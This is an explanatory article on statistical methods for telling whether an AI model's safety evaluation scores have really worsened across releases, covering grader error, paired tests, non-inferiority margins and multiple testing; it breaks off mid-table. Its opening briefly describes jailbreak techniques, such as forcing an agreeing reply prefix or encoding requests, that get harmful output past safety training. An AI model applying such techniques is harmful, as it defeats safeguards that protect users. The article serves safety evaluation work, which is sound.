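# Tracking a model's safety score across releases: tests between successive evaluation runs and what they miss

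## The safety score, the series and the step test

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model produces harmful output when someone tries to get it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these evaluations before they release a new model, and outside auditors run their own. New models appear every few months, so the same evaluation soon produces a series of scores, one for each version. Developers and auditors want to use this series to tell whether the newest version is less safe than earlier ones. This is hard because the score of an unchanged model varies from one run to the next, and because the answer depends on what they compare the newest version with.

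A release is one version of a model, or of a system built on it, in an ordered sequence of versions. A run is one execution of an evaluation on one release, and gives one score. A series is the ordered set of scores that successive releases get on the same evaluation. A step test statistically compares one release with the release immediately before it.

### How an evaluation becomes a number

The evaluator starts with a set of attack prompts. Some are plain harmful requests, such as asking for help with a phishing website. Others are "jailbreaks", which change the request in a way meant to get it past the model's safety training, for example by adding an instruction to begin the answer with an agreement or by encoding the request as a string of letters and digits. The model answers each prompt, and a grader marks each answer as harmful or not. The grader can be a person or a simple keyword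 search, but it is often a second language model with written instructions, since one run can produce thousands of answers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that draw an answer the grader marks as harmful, so a lower rate is safer. If 25 of 500 prompts draw such an answer, the rate is 5%.

Some developers publish the share of safe answers instead of the share of harmful ones. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, on requests that violate the company's usage policy. The other 1.24% of answers were harmful. Both forms contain the same information, but a fall from 98.76% to 97.5% would look slight even though the share of harmful answers would have roughly doubled.

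Published rates do not all count the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies count goals, not attempts, and call a goal met if any one of many attempts succeeds. In one published comparison they re-examine, one attack method had a single answer per request and the other had 392. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the second method's higher rate was no evidence that it was a better attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the more general point that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the evaluator's sampling method as well as the model. A change in any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A series of rates therefore means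 little unless the evaluator has kept the prompts and the grader fixed or corrected for any change in them.

### Why an unchanged model gets different scores

Even with everything held fixed, a second run rarely reproduces the first exactly, partly because the model's answers vary by chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). The grader sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, drew answers in more than one category. With only two categories, the average share of such prompts fell to between 11% and 18%, depending on how partial compliance was treated. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the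 size of the effect in the largest commercial models remains open.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes its most probable next word, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs at this setting on a fixed set of prompts. Only 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, because the computer processes prompts in batches, and a different batch changes the order of the arithmetic enough to change an occasional word. The verdict changed on 1.0% to 4.3% of the items. These changes nearly cancelled out in the total, but the paper's summary measure of harm still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats of each model. A developer who saw a movement of that size between two releases might well look for a cause in the training.

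The choice of prompts also adds variation. The five hundred prompts are a sample from a far larger population of things people might ask, and another five hundred from the same population would give a different score.

The grader also makes mistakes, some of them random. In Larsen's data, one model gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and the grader gave mixed labels to the answers for 9 of those prompts. Errors that lean one way distort the score more. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a language-model grader with a human annotator on 855 answers. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but the grader marked 114 answers (13.3%) as unsafe and the human marked 83 (9.7%).

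Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If α is the true rate, the score to expect is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The expected scores are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the grader misses more harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the other. When true rates are low, as they usually are for recent models on plain requests, the wrongly flagged answers dominate. At a true rate of 1%, a grader that catches every harmful answer but also flags 2% of the harmless ones will report about 3%.

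This sort of error matters less for a series when it is constant, because it then pushes every score the same way, but it can vary. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers when the assistants worked without stored memory, and 112 of 678 when they had it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against 6,642 human labels, found that grader accuracy varied with the model and the attack, and was close to chance on average. The human labellers saw only answers that an earlier automated grader had flagged as harmful, so that average describes performance on contested cases, not on the many plain refusals.

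### The standard error of a rate

Statistics can put a size on the part of this variation that comes from chance. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the true rate when only chance separates them. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 5% on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about 0.97 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the rate, from 3.1% to 6.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. ExecutiveGov reported that draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators publish such intervals or standard errors with their scores.

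Miller shows that the variance behind this figure is the sum of two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from chance in the answers. Their proportions can differ greatly at the same score. If a model always complies with 5% of the prompts and always refuses the rest, a re-run on the same prompts will give exactly 5% again. If it instead complies half the time with 10% of the prompts and always refuses the rest, its average score is also 5%, but re-runs on the same prompts will scatter by about 0.7 points. The formula gives 1 point in both cases because it also allows for other prompts the evaluator might have picked.

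Whether that allowance is right depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the paper, the simple standard error is valid for the wider universe but too large for the fixed set. For safety, the wider universe is usually what matters, because attackers do not limit themselves to the evaluator's questions.

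The formula can also give far too small a value, because it assumes that prompts are independent. Attack sets often contain many rewordings of the same request. If 500 prompts consist of 50 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the evaluator has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error is 3 points instead of 1. Miller found that in real reading-comprehension data, where several questions share one passage, the correct standard error could be three times the simple one. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent either. Collecting them helps average out the randomness in the model's answers, but each prompt should still count as one observation.

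The standard error also leaves out grader bias, which stays the same however many prompts the evaluator adds. When the score is zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd because the true rate could still be above zero. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers on 520 prompts barely help to distinguish a true rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, since that result is 77% as probable under the higher rate as under the lower.

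### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarm and power

Suppose release A scores 4% on 500 prompts and the next release, B, scores 6% on 500 prompts, a rise of 2 points. The standard error of a difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 1.4 points.

A step test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the true rate has not changed. It then asks how surprising the data would be on that assumption. The p-value is the probability of a rise at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For A and B it is about 0.07. By convention an evaluator reports a decline in safety only when the p-value is below 0.05, so this step raises no alarm. (A p-value of 0.07 does not mean a 7% chance that the two releases are equally safe. It is a statement about the data given the hypothesis, and the reverse would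 need further assumptions.)

A false alarm is a test result that indicates a decline when the true rate has not changed. With a threshold of 0.05, and if the standard error is right, about one test in twenty on unchanged models will be a false alarm. An evaluator can lower the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the test then has less power.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real decline of a given size. With 500 prompts per release, it is often low. If the true rate goes from 5% to 10%, the test just described will detect the decline about nine times in ten. If it goes from 5% to 7%, the test will detect it less than four times in ten, and the evaluator would need roughly 1,700 prompts per release to reach the customary 80% power. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, frames the problem as how many items one needs to detect a given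 gap at 80% power. Miller's worked example requires about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with a paired test, which removes some of the noise by comparing the two models question by question. When power is low, failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none. To show that a release is no worse, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable.

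### What to compare a release with

Miller notes that a score usually has no meaning on its own. It needs a reference for comparison, and a developer can choose from three.

The obvious comparison for a new release's safety score is with the previous release. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of policy violations, user wellbeing, child safety, and bias and integrity. A baseline test instead compares every later release with a fixed earlier one, the baseline. The score can also be compared with an absolute limit, which involves no earlier release. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, a vendor's guide to its own testing tool, recommends both a baseline and an absolute limit. The user records a baseline and re-runs the same attacks over time to compare the results with it, and a sample script blocks deployment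 when the attack success rate exceeds 15%.

A third release, C, scores 8%, again on 500 prompts, so the series is 4%, 6%, 8%. All figures are invented, and the tests treat the three runs as independent.

| Reference for release C | Comparison | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release (B) | 8% against 6% | p-value about 0.11 | No decline detected |
| Fixed earlier release (A) | 8% against 4% | p-value about 0.004 | Less safe |
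| Absolute limit of 15% | 8%, interval 5.6% to 10.4% | Whole interval below the limit | Acceptable |

These verdicts are all correct, because each check covers something different. The step test measures the effect of the latest update, the baseline test measures the total change since A, and the limit checks whether the present level is tolerable, whatever the history. But a developer who runs only step tests would have passed both B and C, even though C's measured rate was twice A's. A developer who checks only the limit would not notice the rise until the rate neared 15%.

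Each reference has a weakness. The previous release changes as the series continues, so the standard can drop during a gradual decline. A fixed baseline also has a noisy score, and if the developer picks it afterwards because it scored unusually well, later releases will look worse than they are. A limit is a policy choice, and a check that ignores the standard error will be unreliable near it. With a limit of 10%, release C would pass on its score alone, although its interval extends past the limit.

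All three references also use totals, which can hide changes that offset each other. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 exam questions ten times each to two successive versions of Meta's Llama model. The average score rose by 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. The test measured knowledge, not safety, and the models were small, but an attack success rate could also stay the same while a release became easier to attack in one area and harder in another.

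A safety score may rise because of chance, the grader or the model, and it may stay flat even when safety has declined. When does a series of these scores show that a model has become less safe?

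## Comparing one release with the one before

Suppose 500 attack prompts produce 25 harmful answers (failures) from one release and 37 from the next. The attack success rate has risen from 5% to 7.4%. To judge whether this 2.4-point rise is more than chance, we need to know whether the two runs used the same prompts, because that determines which test is right.

### Different prompts in each run

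If the evaluator drew a fresh set of 500 prompts for each run, the two scores are independent and the two-proportion test applies. The evaluator first pools the runs. There were 62 failures in 1,000 answers, or 6.2%, and on the null hypothesis both releases have this rate. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.062 × 0.938 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.0153,

or 1.53 percentage points. The observed rise is 1.57 times as large as this, which gives a p-value of about 0.12.

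This p-value is two-sided, so it counts falls of 2.4 points or more as well as rises. A one-sided p-value, like the 0.07 for releases A and B, counts only rises, and here it is about 0.06. A one-sided test has more power to detect a decline in safety, but the evaluator must choose it before seeing the scores, because picking the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

The two-proportion test assumes the difference follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation when both runs have dozens of failures but a poor one when data are scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars built on this approximation are usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. A large prompt set doesn't solve the problem if failures are rare, since 500 prompts at a 0.4% failure rate produce only about two failures.

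Fisher's exact test, which OpenAI has also used in its reporting, avoids the approximation. The evaluator takes the 62 failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would put 37 or more of them in the later run. This would happen about 7.5% of the time, or 15% if equally uneven splits in the other direction count too. The p-value is a little higher than with the two-proportion test because failures come in whole numbers, so the test can't have a false alarm rate of exactly 5% and stays below it. With very few failures, the calculation is almost the same as for coin tosses. If the old release had no failures in 500 and the new one has five, the one-sided p-value is about 0.03, compared with about 0.06 if the new one has four.

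### The same prompts in both runs

Developers often put the same prompts to both releases. The scores are then no longer independent, because a prompt that gets past one release is more likely than average to get past the next. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare the situation to a medical study that tests the same patients before and after treatment. The evaluator needs to know what happened on each prompt as well as the two totals:

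| | New release safe | New release fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release safe | 455 | 20 | 475 |
| Old release fails | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 463 | 37 | 500 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 28 prompts whose outcome changed. The other 472 have no effect on the difference between the scores, which is 37 − 25 = 20 − 8 = 12 failures. If the two releases are equally safe on average, a prompt that changed is as likely to have become safe as to have become a failure, so the evaluator can treat the 28 prompts as 28 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 20 or more heads is about 0.018. Doubling it to cover the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.036, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The same scores on separate prompts gave a p-value of 0.12.

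The improvement comes from a smaller standard error. Kübler and colleagues show that, under the null hypothesis, the variance of the difference is the share of prompts whose outcome changed, divided by the number of prompts. Here that gives a standard error of √(0.056/500), or 1.06 points instead of 1.53. In their example, with accuracy near 50% and about 10% of outcomes changing, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of 2.2. They designed the method to check whether a compressed or accelerated copy of a model is worse than the original. For one such copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an accuracy drop of only 0.79 points gave a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002.

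Successive releases will usually differ more than a model and its compressed copy, so pairing helps less. If two releases each failed on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, 9.5% of outcomes would change, and the paired standard error would be no smaller than the unpaired one. Pairing is still worth doing, since it takes no extra work when the prompts are the same. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle conflicts between what they know and what a prompt tells them, uses McNemar's paired test where the questions are identical and the unpaired two-proportion test where they come from different periods. In one comparison of two ways of prompting the same model, 22 of 902 questions changed in one direction and 5 in the other. The net change was only 1.9 points, but the p-value was 0.002.

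### The share of prompts whose outcome changed

In the worked example 28 of 500 prompts changed outcome, or 5.6%. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this share as a drift statistic for consecutive versions of a deployed system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. The developer estimates the probability on a fixed set of requests.

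The share of changed outcomes can be large even when the average barely moves, because it counts changes in both directions, which cancel out in the average. If 60 of 500 prompts newly fail and 58 become safe, 23.6% have changed, but the attack success rate has risen by only 0.4 points. McNemar's test will show no decline in safety, which is a fair result for the average. Abbas and colleagues don't treat a high share as a fault in itself, since an update can change outcomes for the better. They recommend using it to find requests that need inspection, and they note that it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Their paper is a proposal and contains no measurements of the statistic.

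Some of the changes are also noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 saw the same 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18, even though the model was the same. Cacioli checked single answers from two Llama versions against ten answers per question. Of the 329 questions on which the single answers indicated a change, 25% had not reliably changed, and the single answers missed 42% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

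To interpret the share of outcomes that change between releases, a developer needs to know the share that change between two runs of the same release. If 4% of outcomes change when the old release runs twice, a share of 5.6% between releases is mostly noise. This noise changes outcomes in both directions equally often, so it does not bias McNemar's test, but it does reduce the test's power.

Kübler and colleagues also conclude from the same mathematics that prompts on which both models agree add nothing to the test's ability to detect a difference, so they recommend removing items whose results are unlikely to change. They report cutting the MMLU-Pro benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This looks risky for safety evaluations, because a prompt that every release has refused so far seems unlikely to change but may well be the one where a new failure would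 matter most.

### Clustered prompts and repeated answers

All these tests assume that prompts are independent. When they aren't, a paired test can be badly misleading, because so few prompts decide the result. Suppose the 28 changed prompts are really seven requests in four wordings each, and all four wordings of a request changed together. Five requests newly fail and two have become safe. A five-to-two split is common in seven coin tosses, and the exact p-value is 0.45 instead of 0.036.

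Miller, whose paper introduced much of this reasoning to language-model evaluation, gives a standard error for paired comparisons with clusters. Take the change in outcome on each prompt (1 for newly failing, −1 for newly safe, 0 otherwise), subtract the average change, and add up the results within each cluster c to get a sum S_c. Then

standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ S_c²),

where n is the number of prompts. If changes within a cluster tend to go the same way, the sums are large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, the formula gives about the same value as without clusters.

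Another method is to resample whole clusters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions about self-interested behaviour, each in six paraphrases written by a language model. He drew thousands of random samples of the questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. He also checked the procedure on unchanged models by running all the questions twice for every model and setting. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs should have excluded zero about 5% of the time, and it did so in 2 of 40 cases. An evaluator can run the same check before trusting any step test.

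Repeated answers to the same prompt don't count as separate observations. Treating ten answers to each of 500 prompts as 5,000 observations gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points at a 5% failure rate, when the correct value can still be 0.97. Running the evaluation several times and using only the spread between runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises published confidence intervals that do this.

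The correct procedure is to calculate each release's failure share on each prompt, take the difference, and base the standard error on how these 500 differences vary. McNemar's test in its basic form doesn't apply because it requires a single verdict per prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the part of the variance that comes from chance in the answers. In an example of Miller's where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

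How much pairing and averaging help depends on the evaluation. Wang compared many model pairs and found that random variation in the answers usually added more noise to the paired difference than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over many answers. However, all his data measure correctness, and he didn't adjust for clusters. Both methods could help less in a safety evaluation where most prompts are refused every time.

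The grader adds error that none of these formulas include. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology applications, because they left out the variation due to the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. A step test that uses the same grader on both releases should be less affected. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. That may not hold, because a grader's accuracy can differ from one model to the next.

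### How large a decline the test can miss

A step test that finds no significant change has often had little chance of finding one. The number of prompts needed in each run is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the rise the evaluator wants to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. The two z values come from the bell curve and depend on the false alarm rate and the power. For a one-sided test at 5% with 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.84.

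For a rise from 5% to 6% with separate prompts in each run, V is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.104, and the evaluator needs about 6,400 prompts per run to detect the rise. A two-sided test would need about 8,200. If both runs use the same prompts, V is roughly the share of outcomes that change. When that share is 5.6%, as in the worked example, about 3,500 prompts would be enough. An evaluator with 500 separate prompts per run would detect this rise only about 17% of the time, even though the rise means a fifth more harmful answers.

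Kaplan's measurements show the problem in a real evaluation. He used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, HarmBench, and calculated that the smallest change they could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. One of his models refused 87% of the requests before he fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correct medical advice, and 79% afterwards. A real decline is plausible, since other researchers have found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but with so few requests a drop of 8 points was within the noise. His 30 questions on self-interest could detect smaller changes, of about 3 points, in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time. For models that gave it less consistently, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points.

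### The non-inferiority test

An evaluator who wants to claim that a new release is no worse has to reverse the null hypothesis. Medical statisticians do this to show that a new drug that is easier to take than the standard one works nearly as well. As Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass*, the null hypothesis becomes that the new product is worse by more than a margin, which is the largest worsening that people have agreed to accept. A trial succeeds only if its data rule this out. For a model release, the evaluator calculates an upper confidence bound on the worsening and passes the release if the bound is below the margin.

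Suppose the old release fails on 25 of 500 prompts and the new one on 28 of another 500. The rise is 0.6 points, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.34, so a step test finds nothing. The standard error is 1.42 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is

0.6 + 1.645 × 1.42 = 2.9 points.

If the margin is 2 points, the release does not pass. The data are compatible with both no change and a rise from 5% to almost 8%. Many evaluators use a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) does so, and notes that this is the same as requiring the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval to lie below the margin. At that level, the bound would be 3.4 points.

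Pairing the results by prompt can change whether a release passes. If both runs used the same prompts and 8 outcomes got worse, 5 improved and the rest stayed the same, the 95% bound falls to 1.8 points and the release passes. If 12 got worse and 9 improved, the bound is 2.1 points and the release narrowly fails.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated testing an updated model on 512 examples when its true decline was just beyond the margin. Releasing the model unless the data showed a significant breach of the margin was the wrong test, and it passed the model in 92.7% of trials, compared with 2.9% for a non-inferiority test. It also gives developers a bad incentive, because a smaller and noisier evaluation makes a release more likely to pass, whereas noise makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

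This protection requires many prompts. If two releases are equally safe, with a true rate of 5%, the evaluator needs about 1,500 separate prompts per run for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 5,900 with a 1-point margin. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a 3-point margin, every proposed update failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the original. When an update fails, their procedure keeps the old model, which is reasonable if that model is known to be acceptable. A developer under pressure to release might widen the margin instead.

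For that reason, the evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Choosing its size is harder. Schumi and Wittes explain that statisticians in drug trials often start from the standard drug's benefit over a placebo and require the new drug to preserve a share of it, such as half. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) adapts this rule to image-generating models and sets a minimum margin of twice the standard error of the original model's score. A drawback of this minimum is that an evaluator who uses fewer prompts gets a wider margin.

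The preserve-half rule would also be far too loose for most safety evaluations. If a model without safety training failed on 60% of prompts and the current release fails on 5%, preserving half the benefit would allow the failure rate to rise by 27.5 points. It makes more sense to base the margin on how much additional harm is tolerable, taking the current failure rate into account. A 2-point margin allows 40% more harmful answers when the rate is 5%, and five times as many when it is 0.5%.

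A non-inferiority test is also vulnerable to anything that makes two releases look alike. Schumi and Wittes describe a trial so badly run that each group received a half-and-half mixture of the two drugs. It would probably "show" non-inferiority even if the new drug were worse. A poor grader also makes releases look more alike. If it correctly judges 80% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones, a true worsening of 3 points appears as 1.8 points, which is inside a 2-point margin. Weak attacks can also hide a difference, because prompts that no release fails on can't distinguish a safe release from an unsafe one.

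Evaluation settings also affect the comparison. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the first model's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was 1.2 points lower, and the 95% interval ruled out a gap of more than 3.2 points. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points.

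A release can be both significantly worse than the one before and non-inferior to it. With 10,000 prompts per run, 500 failures before and 590 after give a 95% interval for the worsening of about 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so safety has declined, but it lies entirely below a 2-point margin. The release therefore passes under the evaluator's rule, though a developer who applies that rule at every release may accept many small declines in a row.

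### When no prompt fails

If no prompt fails, the usual standard error is zero, so the evaluator needs another way to bound the failure rate. With a true rate p, the probability of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. For 500 prompts the bound is 0.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end, about 3.7/n. Zhang and colleagues use the two-sided interval for simulations that produced no harmful release in 4,000 trials, and report an upper limit of 0.092%.

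The upper bound on the new release's failure rate also limits how much that rate can have risen since the previous release. If neither release fails on any of 500 prompts, the new release's failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, so the increase is at most 0.6 points. The new release therefore passes a test that allows an increase of 1 point, but not one that allows only half a point. This assumes the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts are 50 requests in ten wordings each, the upper bound on the increase can be as high as 5.8 points.

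## Why a chain of step tests raises false alarms and misses slow decline

A developer who makes four releases a year runs ten step tests in two and a half years. Each test may be sound by itself, but errors build up over the chain. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, describe two ways this happens when a regulator approves a series of software updates. With enough tests, chance alone will produce a wrong verdict somewhere, and a run of small declines, each within tolerance, can add up to a large one. Both problems follow from elementary probability, so they affect safety scores too.

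### Ten tests at the 5% level

Suppose ten successive updates leave the true attack success rate unchanged. Each test then has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the ten would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate.

Step tests are not independent, because neighbouring tests share a run. The step from release A to B and the step from B to C both use B's score. If each score X varies by chance with variance σ², then

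Cov(X_B − X_A, X_C − X_B) = −Var(X_B) = −σ².

Each difference has variance 2σ², so the correlation between them is −1/2. An unluckily high score for B makes the first step look like a decline and the second like an improvement. Steps that share no run are uncorrelated. (These figures assume fresh prompts for each run. With a fixed prompt set the correlation is still −1/2 if every pair of releases is equally alike.)

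With one-sided tests, this correlation means that the chance of at least one false alarm is at least 40%. A high score for B can set off an alarm at the first step, but it makes one at the second step less likely. False alarms therefore rarely occur at neighbouring steps, so the same average number of alarms is spread over more series. Slepian's inequality (1962) shows that if jointly normal test statistics have no positive correlations, the chance that they all stay below their thresholds is at most what it would be under independence. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) proves a version that doesn't require normality. Its example is a ranked list of players, with tests of whether each player is as good as the next. The result requires only that the scores be independent and that each test statistic rise with one score and fall with the other. Step tests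 on fresh prompts meet both conditions.

With two-sided tests, at most 40% of series have a false alarm. B's high score can now cause two alarms, one for an improvement and one for a decline, so the alarms are concentrated in fewer series. The 40% limit follows from Šidák's 1967 inequality, which holds for normally distributed test statistics however they are correlated. Achard, Borgnat and Gannaz (2020) state the inequality in full in *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption*. *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2026) proves a strict version, which puts the rate below 40% whenever any two of the tests are correlated.

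The chain's false-alarm rate cannot exceed 50%, the sum of the ten separate 5% chances, however the tests depend on one another. The chain would reach this limit, called the union bound, only if two alarms never occurred in the same series. For scores with equal variances, the rate is about 42% for one-sided tests and 36% for two-sided ones, so 40% is a good working figure for both. An evaluator who calculates two-sided p-values but acts only on rises is running one-sided tests at 2.5%, and the floor is then 22%.

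### Several harm categories per release

Developers usually report more than one safety score. If a release has ten harm categories and each gets its own step test, the 40% chance of at least one false alarm applies to that single release. Over ten releases there are 100 tests, and if nothing has changed, the chance rises to 99.4%, with an average of five false alarms. These percentages assume that errors are independent across categories, which is reasonable when each category has its own prompts. A fault that affects every category, such as a change in the grader, would produce several false alarms at once.

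MongoDB, a database company, had this problem on a larger scale with tests of its software's speed. Its system compared each result with the preceding run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, and raised an alert if any difference exceeded a threshold, by default 10%. Daly, Brown and colleagues (2020) report in *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* that the system opened 2,393 tickets over five months, which staff reduced to 160, of which 24 were useful. The system also missed real changes smaller than the threshold, or caught them only later, when noise pushed the measured difference above the threshold and the alert pointed to an unrelated update. Much of the trouble came from using one threshold for both steady and noisy tests, so a safety team that uses proper standard errors should do better than one useful alert in a hundred.

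### The Bonferroni correction and its cost

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the family-wise rate at or below 5% over ten tests, the evaluator runs each test at the 0.5% level. This works even if the tests depend on each other, by the union bound.

Šidák's correction is slightly less strict, setting each test's level at 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.512%. *False Discovery Rate Computation* (2020) describes it as exact for independent tests and too lenient for negatively dependent ones. For step tests, that leniency is a concern only when the tests are one-sided, because Šidák's inequality keeps the overall false alarm rate of two-sided tests at or below 5% whatever their correlation. Either way, the difference between 0.512% and 0.5% hardly matters.

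Statisticians have also developed corrections for comparing neighbours in an ordered list. Spurrier and Lee (1995) published tables of critical values for these comparisons in *Successive comparison between ordered treatments*. *Stepwise multiple tests for successive comparisons of treatment effects* continues that work, with increasing doses of a drug as its example. For one-sided step tests, these corrections can improve little on Bonferroni, which already gives a true family-wise error rate of about 4.9%.

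Using a stricter significance level for each test reduces power. At a 5% failure rate with 500 prompts per run, a one-sided test at the 5% level flags a measured rise of about 2.3 points, while a test at the 0.5% level requires a rise of about 3.6 points. Testing harm categories separately makes the level stricter still. With ten categories and ten releases, each test must run at the 0.05% level. Detecting a jump from 5% to 10% with 80% power then takes about 940 prompts per category in each run, compared with 340 for a single test at the 5% level.

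Bonferroni also requires the evaluator to know the number of tests in advance, and a series of releases has no fixed end. The evaluator could use half the remaining allowance at each release, so that the first test runs at 2.5%, the next at 1.25%, and so on. The tenth would run at 0.005%, and with 500 prompts it would miss a jump from 5% to 10% about four times in five. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting errors only within a window of recent releases. When a test leaves the window, its share of the allowance can be used again, but the method no longer limits errors over the whole series.

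A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an evaluator who has many categories and expects some of them to have changed. If none have changed, every alarm is false, and the approach is about as strict as a family-wise correction. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, can exceed its stated rate when tests are negatively dependent, but Chi and colleagues show that it does so by at most a constant factor, however many tests there are.

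Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sets a very strict threshold for its speed tests. It compares 12 to 24 measurements from before a code change with 12 from after it, and flags the change only if the difference exceeds both seven standard errors and 2%. The system still raises false alarms and misses slowdowns. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a year's data, 12.5% of 3,912 groups of alerts were false and another 31.2% were unresolved. In 6.8% of the groups, a person had added an alert that the system had missed. The 6.8% figure is probably too low, because it excludes slowdowns that nobody noticed.

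### A rise of one point per release

Now suppose the true rate starts at 5% and rises by one point with each release, reaching 15% at the tenth. The evaluator draws 500 fresh prompts for every run. The table gives the power of one-sided step tests and of baseline tests against the first release, with and without a Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

| Step | True rate after it | Step test at 5% | Baseline test at 5% | Step test at 0.5% | Baseline test at 0.5% |
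|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 17% | 17% | 3% | 3% |
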